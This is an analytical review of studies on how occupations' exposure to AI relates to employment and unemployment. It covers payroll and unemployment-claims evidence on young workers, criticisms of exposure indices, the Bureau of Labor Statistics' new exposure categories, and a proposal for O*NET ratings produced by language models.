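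Broady and colleagues also compared occupations by Copilot score. Employment grew by 4% in the high-scoring group and fell by about 1% in the low-scoring group, over a period that was mostly before chatbots were common at work. Between 2023 and 2024 the high-scoring group shrank slightly while the low-scoring group grew by 2.4%, although a single year's change could have many causes.

### Why a combination of scores predicts unemployment

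An occupation can grow while many of its workers lose their jobs to people with newer skills, so employment figures can miss job losses. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used state records of unemployment benefits from 2010 to 2020. They calculated "unemployment risk" for each major occupation group, state and month by dividing the number of people receiving benefits by the total of recipients and employed workers.

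Frank, Ahn and Moro tested twelve scores, some of which measure computer use, routine work or robots. No single score explained more than 10.7% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupation groups, states and months, and Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%. All twelve together explained 29.8%. The researchers conclude that the scores capture different aspects of AI exposure, and that relying on any one would misrepresent AI's effect on work.

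The combination may also predict unemployment well without measuring exposure to AI, because its weights were chosen to best fit the unemployment records. The table gives some of these weights. Each is the change in log unemployment risk, in standard deviations, when one score rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Computer use | +0.77 |
| Probability of automation, from a 2016 reply to Frey and Osborne | +0.70 |
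| Exposure to robots (Webb) | +0.37 |
| AI exposure (Felten and colleagues, 2018) | −0.11 |
| Suitability for machine learning (2018) | −0.12 |
| Exposure to language models (Eloundou and colleagues) | −0.16 |

The scores closest to today's AI have negative weights, so workers more exposed to language models were less likely to claim benefits, other scores being equal. Language models can't have caused this, because the records end two years before ChatGPT. A preprint with the same title (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) did not include the language-model score, and its combination of scores already explained 29.1%.

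The small number of occupation groups makes a good fit easier to achieve. The records have about 140,000 rows but cover only 22 groups, and each group's scores are the same in every state and month. If the scores were replaced with twelve columns of random numbers, with one number per group in each column, an ordinary regression would still explain on average 12 ÷ 21, or 57%, of the variation in average risk between groups. Frank, Ahn and Moro tested the combination on data they had held back from the fit. This guards against overfitting to particular states and months, but not to the groups unless whole groups are held back.

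They also checked whether the scores explain any variation beyond what education, skills, state, year and season explain. Those controls alone explained 57.4% of the variation, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5%. They interpret the increase as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but note that the study does not establish cause. The twelve scores can also pick up other differences among the 22 groups that the controls miss. Construction workers, for example, have high unemployment risk partly because their work is seasonal, and any score that separates construction from office work will pick up some of that difference.

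### Young workers in exposed occupations

Most studies since ChatGPT sort occupations by exposure and compare how employment changed. The most prominent is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August 2026 with records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It uses the 2023 GPT-4 beta scores to divide occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

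From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%, compared with 6% overall, so the records show no widespread job losses.

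The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. Young workers' departure rates fell in all jobs, and by at least as much in highly exposed ones. Ahn and Carollo found a similar pattern in a government household survey that covers all ages. Since language models arrived, unemployed people from highly exposed jobs have become less likely to find work, relative to others, but employed people in such jobs have not become more likely to lose them. They estimate that the natural rate of unemployment, the rate when the economy is neither booming nor slumping, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points, with considerable uncertainty.

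The comparison with older workers rules out some explanations, such as a drop in demand for what an occupation produces, which should reduce employment among its older workers too. The comparison does not rule out a general hiring freeze, because a freeze hurts people entering the labor market most and exposed jobs often recruit people just out of college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

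They also compared the most and least exposed groups while holding other traits of the occupations constant. The table gives the results for 22- to 25-year-olds in firms that ADP's records cover from 2018.

| Trait held constant | Employment gap, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of job ads offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
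| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for education halves the gap. With all three controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3, so the data are compatible with no gap. Whether to control for education depends on why it matters. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' schooling, or demand for graduates fell for other reasons, researchers should remove that effect. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

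The gap is also much larger in ADP's records than in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was −13.2 points in ADP's records and −2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at −21 and −23 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey, which may explain part of the difference. Without weights, the survey's gap is −4.7 points. The safest conclusion is that young people in exposed office jobs have lost ground in both sources, and that 19% is too high for the economy as a whole.

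Another weakness concerns the estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring, which early versions of the study emphasized. The update gives more prominence to the raw comparison. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers' summary of the update, reports that the firm-level estimates point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the analysis.

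### Weakness before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, which Morgan Frank and a different team first posted in January 2026, challenges the idea that language models started the decline. Frank and colleagues calculated unemployment risk for 2015 to 2025 and compared occupation groups by exposure. Workers in exposed groups, such as computer occupations, normally have much lower risk than construction workers. This advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, after which risk in the most exposed groups leveled off.

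Several other possible causes date from the same months. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology firms were reversing their pandemic hiring, and a tax change had made it more expensive to employ software developers. A regression that included exposure and ChatGPT's release date but not interest rates showed a large, highly significant effect of exposure after the release. When Frank and colleagues let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate, the post-release effect was no longer significant.

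The researchers also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem for graduates. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who took exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their classmates. This reversed the earlier pattern and seemed to point to AI, but the reversal disappeared when the researchers followed every class for the same length of time.

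Studies that begin their comparison at the end of 2022 cannot detect an earlier decline. Lund and colleagues describe one such study, by Dominski and Lee, which found that an extra 10 points of exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points between late 2022 and early 2025. Part of that fall could be the continuation of an earlier trend.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT but interpret them differently. In their records, young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points on their peers during the pandemic and lost all of it by November 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, by another 17 points, including a period when interest rates had stopped rising and then fell. A decline that only corrected the pandemic boom should have stopped once that gain was gone.

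Frank and colleagues reply that the gap has widened gradually, with no jump at ChatGPT's release, and that it shrinks when the researchers control for education. Both facts fit a generally weak market for new graduates. The lack of a jump is only modest evidence against AI as the cause, though, because firms adopted AI gradually and, as Frank and colleagues point out, its abilities were improving both before and after the release.

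Some of the conflict comes from the different outcomes the two teams measure. Most new graduates who can't find a first job are not eligible for unemployment benefits, so a hiring freeze for 22-year-olds could leave the claims data almost unchanged. The rise in the claims data also starts from an unusually low point in early 2022, and by 2025 risk was close to its pre-pandemic level, so part of the early increase may be a return to normal. Interest rates rose sharply only once in those years, just as chatbots were spreading, so a regression has little information to separate their effects.

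### Do the scores measure AI or cognitive work?

These comparisons all depend on the scores ranking occupations by exposure to AI and not by something else. Mouchel and colleagues argue that because nobody can observe exposure, researchers must show that a score is valid instead of assuming it. Rai tested three scores across 773 occupations by comparing them with an index of the cognitive abilities each job requires.

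| Score | Correlation with cognitive ability |
|---|---|
| AIOE | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 ratings (Eloundou and colleagues) | 0.70 |
| Webb's patent index | 0.13 |

Occupations with higher AIOE scores or GPT-4 ratings also pay more, but when Rai held cognitive content constant, higher-scoring occupations paid less on both measures. Wages in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations began to diverge before ChatGPT came out, which seemed to show that the scores had predictive power. The divergence almost vanished when he controlled for cognitive content. Controlling for how routine a job is made little difference, so the scores track cognitive content in particular.

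The wage result is the most damaging part of the objection, because a score that predicts changes from before a technology was in use probably measures something other than exposure to that technology. The correlations are less damaging, since any good measure of exposure to language models would give mental work higher scores. A correlation of 0.70 also means cognitive ability accounts for only about half of the variation in the GPT-4 ratings (0.70² = 0.49), compared with 72% for the AIOE.

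*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) makes a similar point using 11 indices and 207 occupations. A single factor, which the paper calls general "cognitive AI relevance," accounts for 62% of the variation in the indices. A second factor accounts for another 15% and separates indices that measure AI helping workers from those that measure AI replacing them.

This weakens one of the robustness checks in the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, including the 2018 machine-learning rubric, the AIOE and the Copilot scores, and each time found a 10% to 13% fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed group. Measures that share a large cognitive component would give similar results even if some other change in office work had caused the decline. The five did not include Webb's index, which is nearly unrelated to cognitive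 ability. It would be an interesting comparison, though a poor test of language models, and Rai notes that nobody has yet shown that it measures AI exposure correctly.

### Separating AI from other traits of office work

Controlling for the traits that go with exposure requires occupations that differ in exposure but are alike in those traits, and few such occupations exist. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates, and only two can be done from home. Comparing the top and bottom of the ranking therefore mostly means comparing office workers with manual workers, and a regression has to extrapolate to estimate outcomes for highly educated but unexposed occupations.

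Comparing occupations within narrower groups avoids some of the guessing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, with only small differences by exposure. Where under 30% have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. The gap also appears among jobs that people can't do from home, so remote work can't explain all of it. But the highly exposed jobs in that group include bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, and ordinary software could also be reducing the need for them, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of language models.

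Sensitivity to interest rates is harder to control for because the two teams measure it differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use estimates of how each occupation responded to rate changes before 2020. By that measure, construction is very sensitive and most exposed jobs are not, so controlling for it leaves the gap unchanged. They acknowledge that the estimates mainly reflect goods-producing industries and may miss how the 2022 increases affected knowledge work. Frank and colleagues instead let all exposed occupations respond to the current interest rate, which can attribute the effects of other changes in 2022 to interest rates. A better test would measure how office occupations responded to earlier rate increases unrelated to AI.

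Studies disagree about how much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring is explained by remote work. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to payroll records, and the link remained. They attribute the difference to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job ads, and possibly to how each team defined a junior worker. Yin and colleagues showed that changing the model that rates the tasks can also change the size or even the sign of estimates like these.

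Evidence specific to AI would be more convincing than additional controls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where people mostly work with it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of automated use and had no significant relationship with collaborative use. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that difference. But this is still a comparison between occupations, and jobs whose tasks people readily hand over to Claude may also be jobs that firms can easily send abroad or leave unfilled.

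The most direct test is to compare the same occupation in firms that do and don't use AI. ADP's records don't identify firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. The states differ in other ways too, and those that use Claude most may also have the most technology firms.

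Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms advertising jobs for generative AI specialists began to fall behind other firms in junior employment in 2023. But Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment overall had already stopped keeping pace with senior employment by mid-2022. Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that is already cutting costs may be more likely to do so. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* concludes that most studies linking exposure to employment can't separate AI from other influences on the economy. To separate them, researchers would need records of which firms and workers use AI, and ideally a reason for adoption unrelated to a firm's hiring plans, such as a software supplier adding AI tools for some customers before others.

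## Official ratings from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and O*NET

Researchers still disagree about whether exposure scores predict changes in employment, but US agencies have started to use them in official products. On August 27, 2026, BLS sorted the occupations in its employment projections into four categories of AI exposure (low, moderate, high and very high) by combining scores that others had published. The O\*NET program is considering a proposal for 16 ratings of its own, which language models would produce.

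### How BLS built its categories

BLS drew on five indices. Three estimate what AI could do: the AIOE, the 2023 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and the GPT-3.5 ratings of Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two, Anthropic's observed exposure and Microsoft's applicability score, are based on records of how people use Claude and Copilot.

The five indices use different scales, so BLS replaced each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations in the same index with a strictly lower score. Eloundou and colleagues published six scores for each occupation (alpha, beta and zeta, each from human and from GPT-4 ratings). BLS ranked occupations on all six and took the median of the six ranks, so it did not have to choose one rater or one E2 weight.

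BLS publishes projections for 831 detailed occupations, but some of the five indices don't cover all of them, so 211 of the 4,155 ranks were missing. BLS predicted each missing rank from the occupation's other ranks and its major group, such as office and administrative support. Only 5% of all ranks are predictions, but they are concentrated in 75 occupations, which lack nearly three of their five ranks on average. The categories of those 75 depend heavily on what is typical of their group, so an unusual occupation among them may look more ordinary than it is.

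BLS then calculated the median of each occupation's three theoretical ranks and the median of its two usage ranks. Finally, it used a clustering algorithm, which it doesn't name, to sort the occupations into four groups, putting those with similar pairs of medians together.

The building inspector can illustrate the steps. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Ranks | Result |
|---|---|---|
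| Combine the six scores of Eloundou and colleagues | 0.40, 0.50, 0.52, 0.58, 0.60, 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Take the median theoretical rank | AIOE 0.80; Eloundou 0.55; Eisfeldt 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Take the median usage rank | Claude 0.30; Copilot 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Assign a category | Theoretical 0.55; usage 0.40 | Moderate |

The last step assumes an algorithm that puts each occupation in the group with the nearest center, with centers at (0.40, 0.40) for the moderate group and (0.65, 0.60) for the high group. The inspector is 0.15 from the moderate center and 0.22 from the high one.

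One company's usage records can change an occupation's category more easily than one theoretical index can. The theoretical median is the middle of three ranks, so the AIOE rank of 0.80, which is far from the other two, could rise to 0.99 without changing it. The usage median is the average of two ranks, so each usage index always counts for half. If the inspector's Claude rank rose from 0.30 to 0.70, the usage median would rise to 0.60 and the inspector would move into the high group.

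### Five sources that share assumptions

Three of the five indices depend on the 2023 rubric: the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, the ratings of Eisfeldt and colleagues, and Anthropic's observed exposure, which uses the rubric in its feasibility filter. When the two theoretical ranks based on the rubric are close together, the AIOE rank has little effect on the median, which can't fall outside the range between them. For many occupations, the theoretical half of the category therefore depends almost entirely on the 2023 rubric.

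BLS acknowledges that its theoretical sources describe AI as of mid-2023 or earlier. The usage data are newer, from 2024 for Copilot and 2025 for Claude, but BLS warns that they may reflect early adopters.

Most of the sources concern language models, so a low category is weak evidence of whether a robot could do the work. The categories are probably most reliable for manual jobs. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, describes a Budget Lab at Yale comparison of seven exposure measures. The measures consistently rated plumbers as minimally exposed but differed more on jobs near the top of the exposure range.

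### What ranking discards

Percentile ranks make the five indices comparable by discarding the absolute level of exposure. The table shows the effect on four occupations, using invented scores.

| Occupation | Score now | Rank now | Score if AI improves at everything | Rank | Score if AI improves only at nursing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
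| Nurses | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Clerks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Programmers | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If AI improves equally at everything, or in any other way that preserves the ranking of occupations, scores rise but no occupation changes category. If AI improves only at nursing, the clerks fall from 0.50 to 0.25 in the ranking, although AI is as good at their work as before. A user who saw clerks move to a lower category in a later edition could easily conclude that they had become less exposed to AI.

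Ranking also distorts the distances between occupations. Many occupations have an observed exposure of zero. If 300 of 800 did, they would all have a rank of 0, and an occupation with a score of just 1% could have a rank of 0.375. Computer programmers (75%) and data entry keyers (67%) are eight percentage points apart but would have nearly the same rank, because few occupations score that high.

BLS states that the categories are relative and that "very high" doesn't mean a high level of exposure in absolute terms, but the labels are still easy to misread that way. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, 206 occupations are rated very high, about a quarter of the total. With a method based on ranks, a substantial share of occupations would probably receive the top label even if AI could do very little.

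The method suits career counseling, the use BLS has in mind. A student choosing between two occupations mostly needs to know which is more exposed, and the ranks show this even if people disagree about what a score of 0.4 means. The ranks can't show whether exposure has grown since the last edition. BLS will publish its next projections in 2027 but has given no date for revising the categories.

### Exposure categories beside job projections

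BLS introduced the categories alongside its projections for 2025 to 2035, in which total employment grows by 3.5%, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million (*Employment Projections*, 2026). The categories are separate from the projections, and occupations in the same category can have opposite employment prospects.

Customer service representatives, web developers and personal financial advisors are all rated very high, while firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners are rated low. BLS projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, partly because computers will handle more customer inquiries. But it projects that the number of web developers will grow by nearly 4%, slightly faster than total employment.

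Some of the projected declines in office jobs have little to do with language models. BLS expects the number of telephone operators to fall by nearly 28% as companies turn to automated phone systems, TechInformed reports. AI can also create demand for work it can't do. Nordqvist notes that BLS expects electrician jobs to grow by 9%, partly because data centers and AI need more electricity.

The projections account for AI differently. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, staff assume that productivity and technology will advance much as they have in the past, and adjust individual occupations only where they find convincing evidence of a change. BLS slides show that staff chose which occupations to research using first the scores of Felten and colleagues, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues. The categories and the projections therefore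 share some inputs. If very exposed occupations had weaker projections on average, that would partly reflect where BLS staff had looked for AI's effects, and wouldn't be independent evidence that exposure reduces employment.

EDD, California's employment department, said it was working to combine the state's employment data with exposure measures like the BLS categories. In July 2026, before BLS released its categories, EDD and the California Policy Lab launched a tracker of unemployment claims in occupations with different levels of exposure. A tracker that used the BLS categories would need to keep each occupation in its original group. Otherwise, a revision could shift the trend simply by moving occupations between groups.

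### Sixteen proposed ratings for O\*NET

Putka and colleagues ended their June 2026 review of exposure studies by proposing 16 indices. Putka and Voss work at HumRRO, a research organization that specializes in the psychology of work, and Lewis works at the National Center for O\*NET Development.

| Indices | What they would rate |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Whether AI has the knowledge and skills an occupation requires, and which software and other skills are related to AI |
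| 5–8 | AI's ability to automate or augment an occupation's tasks, one at a time and all together |
| 9–12 | The same for cooperative behavior that task lists leave out |
| 13–16 | The same for the job as a whole, and for individual job advertisements |

Indices 5 and 6 are the closest to existing exposure scores because they rate every O\*NET task. Index 5 would rate automation, in which AI interprets the information, chooses the next step and carries it out without human approval. Index 6 would rate augmentation, in which AI helps a person who remains responsible for the decisions.

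Each task would get separate augmentation and automation ratings, and it could score high on both. For example, AI might be very good at helping a building inspector write reports but unable to issue them, because an inspector has to vouch for the findings. AI might be able to search permit records either with the inspector or alone. The 2023 rubric would put both tasks in the same class if a language model halved the time for each. Under the proposal, they would have similar augmentation ratings but very different automation ratings.

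For Indices 7 and 8, language models would rate the whole occupation from its description and full task list, with no averaging. Putka and colleagues want these ratings because an average ignores how tasks depend on one another. If the inspector's whole-job automation rating were well below the average for the separate tasks, site visits might be limiting automation of the other tasks. But a model could also give a lower rating because of text about inspectors in its training data, and a single judgment about a whole job is harder to trace than an average. Frey and Osborne's labels for whole occupations had the same drawback.

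Indices 15 and 16 would account for variation within occupations by rating individual job advertisements. A building inspector who works for a city could then have a different score from one who works for an insurer. The researchers would first screen out advertisements that don't describe the job properly.

### Cooperative and adaptive work

Putka and colleagues' main objection to existing indices is that doing a job well involves more than completing its tasks. Psychologists use "contextual performance" for behavior that supports a worker's colleagues and organization, such as cooperating with others or volunteering to train a new colleague. Little of this appears in O\*NET's task statements. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect contextual performance much less than tasks, which would mean that current scores overstate AI's effect on jobs.

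That expectation is plausible but untested. Much of the value of helping a colleague comes from trust and knowledge of the workplace, which a chatbot lacks. But new employees can already ask a chatbot many of the questions they would once have asked a coworker.

Measuring contextual behavior would also be difficult. O\*NET has no list of such behavior for each occupation, so Putka and colleagues would have language models write the lists and then rate them. For tasks, the survey of workers provides a check on what the job involves, even if a model rates exposure. Indices 9 to 12 would have no such check unless O\*NET added the new items to its survey.

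Putka and colleagues also considered adaptive performance, which is how well workers adjust when circumstances change. They left it out of the 16 because psychologists disagree about whether it is a personal trait, a process or a part of job performance, but they suggest adding a pair of indices for it later. This may be the more serious omission when a technology is changing jobs, because workers are often left with the unfamiliar cases after software takes over the routine ones.

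### Several models, run several times

The ratings would come from several language models, each run several times with the same prompt. O\*NET would average each model's runs and then average across models. The differences between runs would show how much a rating varies by chance, and the differences between models could be used to estimate its uncertainty.

This design addresses the strongest criticism from Yin and colleagues, whose four models gave very different scores. Putka and colleagues prefer models to human experts partly because having people repeatedly rate more than 800 occupations would be slow and expensive.

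The prompts would define AI and might include a paper on the current state of the technology, which a language model could write. With a common description, every model would rate the same AI system. But if the paper exaggerated what agents can do, it would raise every model's ratings at once. Averaging couldn't remove this error, and the close agreement between models would make the result look reliable. Human experts could reduce this risk by checking the paper, which is far less work than checking thousands of ratings.

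Putka and colleagues avoided usage records because chatbot records cover only some of the ways people use AI at work, and because using them would make O\*NET depend on companies that could stop publishing them. BLS accepted that dependence for two of its five sources.

### Refreshing and checking the ratings

O\*NET would rerun the prompts regularly to keep up with AI, and also whenever it revised an occupation's tasks, knowledge or skills. New tasks would then get ratings without anyone matching old scores to a new list. O\*NET would also keep past ratings so that users could see, for example, how an occupation's scores changed from quarter to quarter.

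Companies retire their models, so O\*NET would have to replace some of its raters. Putka and colleagues propose testing that each replacement is at least as good as the original, but a new model can be just as accurate at ordering tasks and still give higher ratings throughout. To prevent a jump in those charts, O\*NET would need to go beyond this plan and have the old and new models rate the same tasks during an overlap period.

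To evaluate the indices, Putka and colleagues would predict how the scores should relate to one another and to earlier measures, then check those predictions. For example, the average of an occupation's task automation ratings should agree closely with the whole-occupation rating of task automation, because both measure the same thing by different methods. Ratings of cooperative behavior should agree less closely with either. If all 16 indices correlated strongly with one another, they would mostly reflect one general impression of each job.

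They would also compare the new ratings with earlier indices and, in some cases, with independent expert ratings. Agreement with the earlier indices would be weak evidence, since several rest on the 2023 ratings or the same rubric. The plan doesn't include timing people at work with and without AI, so even a successful evaluation would mainly show that the ratings are consistent and agree with other judgments.

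### A recommendation, with a precedent

In the official summary, Putka and colleagues recommend that O\*NET "consider developing" the indices, and in the full text they leave the decision to the program. As of December 2, 2026, O\*NET listed no AI exposure or AI impact index among its changes. The proposal would need money and partners, and Putka and colleagues expect that some of the 16 indices may not hold up in testing. HumRRO presents the indices as a complement to existing research, not a replacement.

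O\*NET has already published ratings from language models for work styles, the personal characteristics that help someone do a job well. In *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings*, Putka, Liu and colleagues (2025) rated 891 occupations on 21 work styles. They wrote a prompt template for each style and gave the model O\*NET's information about the occupation. The ratings agreed well with those of O\*NET's analysts and of experts in personality and job analysis, and O\*NET added them to its database in December 2025. In February 2026, it added career interest ratings for 871 occupations from a method that combines machine learning with expert judgment.

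These projects show that O\*NET can produce and publish such ratings for nearly all its occupations. They are weaker evidence that AI exposure ratings would be accurate. Experts who rate work styles can draw on long experience of what nursing or accounting requires, and those requirements change slowly. Experts on AI's abilities disagree with one another, and their answers can be out of date within a year.

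### The Labor Department's request for comments

Separately, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026), a notice dated June 9, sought public comments by August 10 on how to modernize the whole O\*NET program and on CareerOneStop, the department's website for job seekers. For O\*NET, it emphasized more current and more detailed data that work better with other systems. More current task lists would help exposure research whatever the department decides about AI ratings. The department was only gathering information and offered no contracts, though it said the comments could influence later plans and purchases.

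1EdTech (2026) and a coalition of education, workforce and technology groups urged the department to focus on maintaining authoritative data rather than building another public website. They also asked for open technical standards, workers' control over their own data, and transparency about AI.

The National Career Development Association (NCDA, 2026), which represents more than 7,000 career professionals, supports using AI to classify occupational information, but only as a supplement. It argues that AI-generated data should meet clear standards before the Department of Labor presents them as equivalent to O\*NET's survey and expert data, and that every item should carry its source, date, method, confidence level and limitations.

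The NCDA's advice applies to the proposed task ratings. Putka and colleagues suggest showing them on O\*NET's public website and publishing them in the database with the importance and frequency ratings. Users could then see a worker survey's estimate of a task's importance next to a language model's estimate of whether AI can automate it, and trust both equally. Labels could prevent this. The spread between the models' ratings could supply part of the confidence level, but O\*NET would have to mark it as a measure of disagreement between models, not of accuracy.
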